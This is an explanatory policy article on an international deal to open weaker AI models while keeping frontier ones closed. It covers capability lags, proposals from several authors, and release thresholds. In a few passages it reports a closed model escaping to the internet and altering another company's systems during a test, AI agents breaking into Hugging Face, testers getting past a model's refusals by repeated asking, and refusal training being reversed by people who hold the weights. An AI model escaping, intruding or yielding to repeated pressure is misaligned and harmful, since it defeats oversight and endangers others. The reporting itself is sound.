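# Releasing weaker AI models openly while withholding the strongest, as part of an international agreement

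## Open weights, frontier models and the idea of a bargain

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The strongest frontier models have so far been closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the developer's own website or software, if at all. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would have states agree on which models can be open. Governments would let developers publish capable models below an agreed level but would keep the strongest closed. The published models would count as a benefit for other states that accept limits and inspection. The parts of this design come from separate proposals and practices, and nobody seems to have combined them all into one plan.

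### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers, or trillions in the largest models, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer can publish the file, or keep it on its own servers and answer requests over the internet through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send the requests.

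Some developers sell access to a model through an API and also release its weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has done this with its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3, as TechInformed, a technology news site, reported. The licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but certain businesses that sell access to it must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. If such a business ignores the licence, Moonshot can go to court, but it can't switch off the business's copy of the model.

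People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that most releases leave out the training data and pipeline. Someone who downloads the trained model can alter it but doesn't have what they would need to train another from scratch.

Open models still offer users a lot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several advantages for users: they can host the model privately and send no data back to the developer, they can adapt it to their own tasks, they pay only for computing power, and the developer can't change or retire the copy they use. Tse and colleagues add that communities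 can tune a model for languages that commercial developers neglect and can run it where the internet connection is poor. They also note that serving and tuning the largest open models takes substantial hardware and expertise. This matters for poorer states, because a model that is free to download can still be expensive to run.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of its controls. With a hosted model, it can watch for misuse, filter requests automatically, ban users, fix weaknesses as they are found, and withdraw the model altogether. None of this works on copies that run on other people's machines, except that users can choose to install a fix. Training a model to decline harmful requests still has an effect after the download, but people who hold the weights can often reverse that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's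 hacking tasks, the testers didn't need to reverse its training, because asking again a few times got them through.

A developer therefore can't undo an open release, but it can still open a closed model later. For an agreement between states, this makes the two possible mistakes very unequal. If the parties withhold a harmless model, they lose some months of benefit and can publish it later. If they publish a dangerous one, they can only prepare for its use. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set their warning levels lower for open models than for hosted ones. They don't conclude that open release is a mistake, and they cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that its benefits may outweigh the added risk.

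### What states would promise, and what they might want back

Most proposals for international agreements on AI safety describe at length what states should give up. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Above that threshold, whether a developer could continue building or deploying the model would often depend on test results, and the developer would also have to meet standards for security and internal governance. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and a few add one above which nobody could. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks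 were unacceptable.

A government that signed would have to keep its own companies from crossing the agreed line and let outsiders check that it had done so. It would probably also have to follow export rules, because the chips that train large models pass through a worldwide supply chain, and a signatory that resold them freely could undo everyone else's restraint. That supply chain is one of the reasons Scholefield and colleagues report for acting internationally. The others are that the harms would cross borders and that competing states may neglect safety.

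A state with no frontier developer would lose little today by accepting a capability limit, because its companies are nowhere near it. But under the agreement it would also have to give up the option of exceeding the limit later, admit inspectors and police its trade in chips, while a few foreign firms kept the strongest models. It would gain some safety in return, but it would gain most of that safety even without signing, provided the frontier states kept their own promises. Its government therefore has an obvious reason to ask what else it would get for signing.

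The usual name for the answer is benefit sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, define it as "efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits". They sort the motives behind such efforts into three groups:

- **Growth.** AI could raise incomes and improve services such as health care and education, but by default the gains may stay in rich countries. Sharing would help low- and middle-income countries to grow and to meet their development goals.
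- **Self-determination.** Most countries may come to rely on foreign AI systems while having little say in how those systems develop. Sharing would give them some of the means to shape the technology themselves.
- **Geopolitical aims.** States that host frontier developers, which in January 2025 chiefly meant the United States and China, may share benefits in order to win partners, open markets or strengthen support for the rules they favour.

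The bargain belongs to the third group. Dennis and colleagues say that benefit sharing could draw states into international cooperation if access to the benefits depended on compliance with safety protocols. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the second motive, because conditional benefits are also a means of pressure. That pressure may be a frontier state's reason for offering the bargain, but it may also deter states that want independence.

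They also distinguish three methods of sharing. A frontier state can share the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods; access to finished systems; or the proceeds, such as part of company profits or tax revenue. Open release is a form of access, as are user applications and APIs. But while a provider can cut off an API customer who breaks an agreement, it can't recall published weights, which are available to members and non-members alike. Open release therefore suits a state that fears dependence better than one that wants leverage.

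Coercion is one of five problems that Dennis and colleagues warn could affect any of these methods. The benefits might spread quickly through the market anyway, making the effort redundant. The parties' interests might conflict too much for any scheme to work. Wider access might put dangerous capabilities into more hands. Frontier states might also hold back for strategic reasons, as they already do with advanced chips. An open-release bargain involves a trade-off between redundancy and danger, because releasing stronger models makes it less likely that people can get something as good elsewhere but increases the harm if someone misuses them.

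### The design in plain terms

Frontier states and recipient states would sign an agreement that sets a release threshold, which might be an amount of training computation, a test result or a distance behind the frontier. Developers would publish the weights of models below the threshold (the open tier) and secure the weights of models above it (the withheld tier). In return, recipient states would accept inspections, export rules and limits on their own AI development. Suppose a developer has two models. The first translates, tutors, writes ordinary software and summarises medical records. The second does all of this better and can also break into a defended company network without human help. The developer publishes the first, and a health ministry abroad downloads it, tunes it to the national language and runs it in its own data centre. The second stays on the developer's servers, where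 selected customers might be allowed to use it under supervision, or the developer might allow no outside use.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of such an offer depends on what the health ministry could download without any agreement. The usual measure is the lag between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Several groups' estimates of this lag for 2026 range from about two months to about seven.

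Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by four months on average. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates. The test for "not significantly better" was lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag was six months.

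The gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier study by the same organisation found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the lag had grown slightly.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to think that four months is too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. And leading closed developers don't always release their best models, so the best models in the data may be weaker than the best that exist.

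A general index is also a poor measure of any particular danger. AISI looked at hacking alone and concluded that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

The figure is based on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically trained novices to ones that require at least ten years of experience, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on these tasks, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In the second kind, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was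 just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking even then. The headline range therefore somewhat understates how far V4-Pro trails on long attacks, though AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

The networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

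A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability, because the frontier doesn't move at an even pace. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models of February, but AISI says this doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the later jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also places Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models.

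Later figures for hacking show no further narrowing of the gap. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI measured this on a separate index of cyber capabilities, so the result can't be compared directly with AISI's numbers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag, about 7 months, on a very different test in which models reason from photographs about assembling IKEA furniture.

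The leading open model is closer on general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. The earlier releases he lists, going back to 2024, were 71 to 130 days behind, with no obvious trend. His count, like Epoch AI's, leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

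Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting out chips and developers of closed models have made distillation harder (distillation means training a model on a stronger one's outputs to copy its abilities). This is a forecast in a news article, and the measurements don't yet support it.

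A lag also grows by a day for every day without a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, matching a closed model from the start of September. If an agreement had taken effect that day with an open tier set a year behind the frontier, it would have offered the health ministry a weaker model than the one Moonshot was already giving away. To offer a more capable one, the signatories would have had to release a model less than about three months old.

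## Proposals that combine open release with withholding

Such an agreement would need a rule for sorting models, a duty to publish the ones that pass, and a promise from other states in exchange. Several proposals from 2024 to 2026 contain one or two of these parts. The groups behind them have very different aims. One wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and another wants American open models to beat Chinese ones.

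### Rules for sorting models

Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed sorting AI technology into three tiers at a May 2026 roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court. Under the scheme, as described in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), developers could release basic and general-purpose technology after filing with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and come under export controls. Core technology affecting national security would in principle stay closed, though the state might allow limited release within a strictly controlled circle.

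This is a scholar's suggestion, which legislators hadn't adopted by mid-August 2026, when Cheung and Wang wrote. The Ministry of Commerce had by then called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. At those meetings, which Reuters reported on 7 July, officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. It's unclear whether they had Chen's tiers in mind.

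Chen's middle tier would be awkward in a bargain with other states, because the models that foreign users most want would need permission to leave China. He is concerned with China's security, and China might prefer to withhold a model even if releasing it would do no harm abroad. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, ties the restriction more closely to danger. Huang would bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the condition on vulnerabilities would cover models that Chinese companies already release openly, such as GLM-5.2, which did well on AISI's hacking tasks.

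*Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 paper by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that developers and governments rely on common tests. It points to an inconsistency in 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek openly released an updated version of its R1 model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the risks that worried Anthropic, as the paper acknowledges, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no agreed test that could settle the question.

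Under Özcan and colleagues' plan, national safety institutes would develop the tests and risk thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. The developer could also set up a sandbox, where outsiders work with the model without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to open in any form, which would leave most of the world without them.

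Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Amodei opposed the ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups.

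Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to it. He thinks this may be possible because AI-assisted biological weapons would threaten China too. But in the same statement, he asks the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Chips are probably among the things China would most want from a deal, so ending these sales could make global testing harder to negotiate.

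His company also has a commercial interest in the matter. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. These commercial interests are a good reason to keep the testers independent of the companies, but they don't show whether the tests are necessary.

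### A duty to publish

Chen, Amodei, and Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish models that pass but wouldn't require them to. A government that had opened its data centres to inspectors in exchange for open models would want more than this, because developers could stop publishing.

Of these proposals, only the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, includes a duty to publish. The leading American labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking competition law. Just Security, a legal commentary site, explains that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms about security problems.

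The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, would give the labs this protection on the condition that they release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions have passed independent risk evaluations. American open releases are currently voluntary one-offs, so software developers can't plan around them, and the institute thinks this is a main reason many choose Chinese models. In the year to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads of open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and American models for 36.5%.

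The released versions would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without exposing the labs' intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute believes such models are possible but admits that the range of capability that would qualify is narrow. The best Chinese models are only a short time behind the labs' strongest, which also suggests a narrow range.

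An international agreement could use the same schedule, but the reward would be harder to transfer because relief from American antitrust law is worth little to a Chinese developer. That developer would need another incentive or an order from its government. The Manhattan Institute also wants the releases to win users away from China, but it asks nothing of the countries where those users live.

### Treaties that control training or chips

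Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty that limits what anyone may train. They belong to the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation best known for warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips carry out, and has three bands:

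- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would ban training, apart from exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, submit its code and data for review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train without approval or oversight. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

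Under a separate limit, nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues say that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and they expect the weights of many such models to be public. They accept that states can't stop people from using published weights, but they think states can prevent large modifications.

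The models already published would form a kind of open tier, but developers could add little to it for some time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the limit for a new model. Scher and colleagues expect the influence of the United States and China to bring in most other states, helped by benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They suggest economic sanctions where stronger incentives are necessary. They don't use new open models to attract signatories.

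Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a clearer exchange, in which compliant states receive chips. He takes the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't comply with international safeguards. Similarly, chip-producing states would export advanced AI chips in large quantities only to countries that an international agency had found to regulate frontier AI properly. A country that stopped complying would lose access to new chips, and its existing ones would soon be out of date.

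Belfield discusses a separate scheme in which the United States and its allies build frontier models together. People in the partner countries could use a model through a central API, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies or public bodies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer access to it. Monitors would check that these organizations didn't copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into the model. Neither option is open release, and the scheme would exclude China. In a footnote about poorer countries, Belfield observes that many international agreements look like deals, such as the Nagoya Protocol, which trades shared benefits for access to genetic resources. He leaves open what those countries could offer in a deal over AI.

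| Proposal | What users could get | What stays closed or banned | Who decides | What is given in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Bing, in Cheung and Wang | Basic models after filing; frontier models after a security assessment | Core technology that bears on national security | Chinese regulators | Nothing |
| Özcan and colleagues | Open weights for most models; vetted downloads or sandboxes for some riskier ones | Models too dangerous for any tier | Developers, using safety institutes' thresholds | Nothing |
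| Amodei, for Anthropic | Open models without dangerous capabilities | Models that tests show to be too dangerous | Mandatory testers, worldwide | Nothing |
| Manhattan Institute | Scheduled open versions of American labs' models | The frontier models, and versions that fail the tests | Independent evaluators | An antitrust safe harbour for the labs |
| Scher and colleagues | Existing open models, and new ones within the training limits | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A US–China council and its technical body | Security and access to AI infrastructure |
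| Belfield, chip agreement | No provision for models | Advanced chips, for states that don't comply | An international agency and chip-producing states | Advanced chips |
| Belfield, allied project | API access or licensed copies for partners | Weights, except for licensed bodies | Mainly the US government | Access to models for partners that contribute |

No government or treaty text seems to offer other states open weights in exchange for limits and inspection. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models while exempting published weights, but withdrew it before it took effect, as Cheung and Wang recount. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has advised the federal government to define which models need testing before their weights become widely available, but its advice doesn't include an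 exchange between states. China promises developing countries access to models through its new World AI Cooperation Organization, but it has already published many of those models for everyone.

### The case for openness at the frontier

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks argues that keeping open models behind the frontier is a mistake. He wrote the article after noticing that companies had begun to do this without a treaty. OpenAI had released gpt-oss two days before its stronger closed model, GPT-5, and Meta had suggested it might not publish its most capable future models.

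Brooks's first argument was that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only when they can be fairly confident that it does serious harm, and he didn't think they could be in August 2025. That year's *International AI Safety Report* had found it unclear how AI affected the balance between hackers and defenders, or real-world attempts to make pandemic pathogens. Brooks judged that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. He also pointed out that developers aren't the only ones who can prevent harm, since banks can block payments and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

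His second argument is that keeping models closed also does harm. If only closed models are good enough for important work, hospitals, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent them from a few companies, and won't be able to inspect the models, adapt them fully or be sure that their data stays private. Brooks calls this "digital feudalism". It should worry a recipient state even more than an American business, because the companies would also be foreign.

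The open-weights letter that Microsoft (2026) published also argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Amodei doubts that wide access will always help defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take several years even if everything went well.

Some of Brooks's evidence is now out of date. The strongest closed models made large gains in hacking in April 2026, and in July OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. But the break-in also gives some support to open release. According to the Manhattan Institute, the safeguards on frontier models blocked Hugging Face's staff when they asked for help analysing the attack, so they finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own servers. Since GLM-5.2 was weaker than the frontier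 models, the incident supports having strong open models more than it supports publishing the strongest ones.

Brooks would publish models by default and make the opponents of release prove their case. The best reply is that this standard of evidence doesn't suit a decision that nobody can reverse. If governments wait for clear proof that a published model does serious harm, millions of people may already have the weights by the time the proof arrives. Özcan and colleagues make this point and would open a model only if there were credible evidence that its risks were manageable.

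In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Brooks would accept a rule requiring outside evaluations before release, with the results sent to bodies such as AISI, and a documented decision that accounts for the known risks. If a model clearly passed or clearly failed, he and Özcan and colleagues would probably agree on what to do. They would disagree when the results were inconclusive, so negotiators would have to specify what happens then. Brooks's objection is strongest against a threshold that keeps every model closed for a fixed number of months, because that would withhold harmless models too.

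American policy doesn't yet meet even the standard that Brooks would accept. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House's voluntary review framework leaves out open-weight models, and that the government doesn't plan to publish the framework. Tech Policy Press published an argument against such an exemption, citing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet and altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, but that doesn't justify testing it less.

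### An agreement assembled from the parts

In this hypothetical example, the United States, China and forty states without frontier developers reach an agreement. The health ministry in one of those forty states wants a model in its national language.

1. Signature. The United States and China form a governing council. The forty other states promise to report larger training runs, to admit inspectors, and to keep any group of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s at a declared site. These terms come from Scher and colleagues. In exchange, the two frontier states promise that their developers will keep publishing models. None of the proposals supplies this promise.

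2. Training limits. The parties can't simply copy Scher and colleagues' ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, because developers would then struggle to produce better models to publish. They let approved developers go higher and hold everyone else to the limit. The closest precedent is Belfield's chip agreement, under which states with approved regulation could buy the chips for frontier training. He expects people to criticise it, as they have criticised the NPT, for dividing states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not.

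3. Release threshold. Safety institutes write the tests, as Özcan and colleagues suggest, and the council adopts a pass mark by consensus. Scher and colleagues supply the voting rule, though they wrote it for other decisions. If the two frontier states can't agree on a first pass mark, nothing in these proposals breaks the deadlock. The risk framework by Tse and colleagues could give them a starting point.

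4. Testing. A developer finishes a model, and independent evaluators test it before release, as both Amodei and the Manhattan Institute want. The rival frontier state would probably want its own experts in the room. Scher and colleagues would place American and Chinese inspectors at training sites, but none of the proposals explains how they could test a rival's strongest model without learning its secrets.

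5. Release. If the model passes, the developer publishes the weights by a scheduled date, under a rule that comes from the Manhattan Institute. If the results are worse, the developer gives access only to vetted researchers, as in Özcan and colleagues' plan, or to licensed bodies, as in Belfield's. It keeps the most dangerous models closed, which matches Chen's top tier.

6. Use. The health ministry downloads the model and tunes it. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and the ministry trains it on 10 billion tokens, the work takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the ministry doesn't have to report it under Scher and colleagues' rules. The hardware is more of a problem. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. Sixteen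 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. To run a model of that size on its own chips, the ministry would need a declared site with inspectors, although privacy was one of its reasons for wanting an open model.

7. Breach by a recipient state. Inspectors suspect one of the forty states of hiding a large cluster. The council approves a special inspection, and if the suspicion proves correct, members apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions and may go on to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues supply these measures, and Belfield adds a halt to chip exports. The state keeps every model it has downloaded, and it can download the next one too.

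8. Breach by a frontier state. Suppose a developer publishes a model above the threshold with its government's approval. Other states can punish that government, but they can't recover the weights. Or suppose a frontier state orders its developers to stop publishing altogether. None of the proposals gives recipient states a remedy for this, and under Scher and colleagues' voting rule either frontier state could block a decision against itself. The forty could answer by suspending inspections. There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses: Russia suspended its part in an arms treaty with the United States before the treaty expired, alleging that the Americans hadn't complied.

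## Ways to set the release threshold

The council in that example needs a release threshold before it can sort models into those to release and those to withhold. It could base the threshold on the amount of computation used in training, on the dangerous things a model can do, or on how far a model trails the best ones. A model that passes on one measure can easily fail on another. The choice of measure also determines whom the parties have to trust for the measurements.

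### Training compute

Training compute is the number of operations, counted in FLOP, used to train a model. The European Union uses it to estimate a model's scale and potential capability, according to *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a guide to the EU rules by the law firm Weil. A rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each training token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on export controls, gives the same total, but the discussion forum LessWrong rejected that essay as machine-written, so its claims need more checking than most.

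A compute threshold suits a treaty because developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. Two governments can agree on that figure even if they disagree about which abilities are dangerous.

The United States used training compute as the measure in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued in January 2025 and soon abandoned. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, feared that stronger models would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and would support hacking and mass surveillance. It gave these reasons in the rule's opening pages, which appear in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that fine-tuning and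 other later training counted towards the total, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by stopping just below the threshold and training the model further afterwards.

A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the threshold abroad, unless an exception applied, such as the one for companies based in listed favoured countries. The rule's text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also required data centres storing such weights to keep them on dedicated devices and to give special protection to any connection through which someone could copy them out within six months.

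None of this applied to published weights. The data-centre conditions end by stating that they don't "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a very large model to one foreign customer, but not to publish it for the whole world. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes BIS as reasoning that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time. An international agreement could use the 10²⁶ threshold, but it would have to drop this exemption, because its purpose would be to stop the publication of models above the threshold.

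Some closed models were exempt too. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule didn't control a closed model that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published one, so the threshold could rise. If someone had published a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ would have been exempt. Llama 3.1 405B, at 38% of the 10²⁶ threshold, was too small to have this effect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the same exemption as a comparison of performance, which would give different results whenever a published model performs well on little compute. The law firm's version is more reliable.

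Companies could classify their own models, using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify them. Governments that distrust each other would want more than self-classification. Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, but the file doesn't show how many tokens the developer trained it on, so inspectors would need the training logs and a record of what the developer's chips were doing. A developer could still hide part of a training run by splitting it between companies or data centres that report separately.

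The American threshold was never properly tested. The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Two days before that deadline, the government told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) complained of burdens on companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had "downgraded" to second-tier status. It promised to formalise the rescission later. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies were left to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule. BIS sent White House reviewers a final rule rescinding parts of the framework in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility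 Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Even with perfect inspection, a compute threshold would misclassify models, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model as training methods improve. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. Yet *The Open-Weight Paradox* places both models close to GPT-4 on some benchmarks. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have put them in different tiers.

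*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), argues that falling costs steadily enlarge the group of actors for whom a dangerous capability is worth acquiring. Cheaper hardware lets more actors afford a training run of a given size, which a compute threshold would still catch. Better algorithms let them reach the same capability with a smaller run, which the threshold might miss.

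Distillation creates a similar gap, because the new model's total leaves out the operations used to train its teacher, the stronger model whose answers it learned from. SiliconANGLE reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3, though there was no evidence that it had used Anthropic's Mythos. The parties could agree to add a share of the teacher's operations to the new model's total, but inspectors would then have to find out which model was the teacher and how much compute its developer had used. That developer might be a foreign rival that keeps the number secret.

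Users can also get better results from a model after training by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the best attempt. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter used for each token. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, spending a million tokens on one problem would take about one 45-millionth of the compute used in training. That extra work might be enough to solve the problem, but a threshold on training compute would not include it.

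A compute threshold also produces errors in the other direction, because a developer can use a great deal of compute on a model that turns out mediocre or contains no information about weapons. BIS's example of a dangerous system was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a model could be far smaller than a general chatbot, so 10²⁶ operations would be a poor test for it.

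### Dangerous capability

The alternative is to test for the abilities that worry governments. Tse and colleagues have worked out how this could apply to open models. They are from Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and is therefore proposing rules for its own products.

They start from red lines and yellow lines in an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a developer needs stronger precautions. The lines cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. To decide where an open model stands, Tse and colleagues weigh four things together:

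- The deployment environment is the setting in which people run the model, including the laws that apply and whether anyone is watching. A hosted model runs through channels that its provider controls. An open one could run in a bank, a hospital or someone's bedroom, in any country.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself. Among the people who might misuse a model, Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tricks, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the original developer's.
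- The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible. Evaluators look especially for bottlenecks, meaning abilities without which an attacker would fail.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It improves when companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for, for example, or when network defenders have better tools.

Tse and colleagues want one overall judgment based on four factors: the model's environment, its threat sources, its capability, and what society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed the fourth. There is no formula, and the factors don't have separate pass marks.

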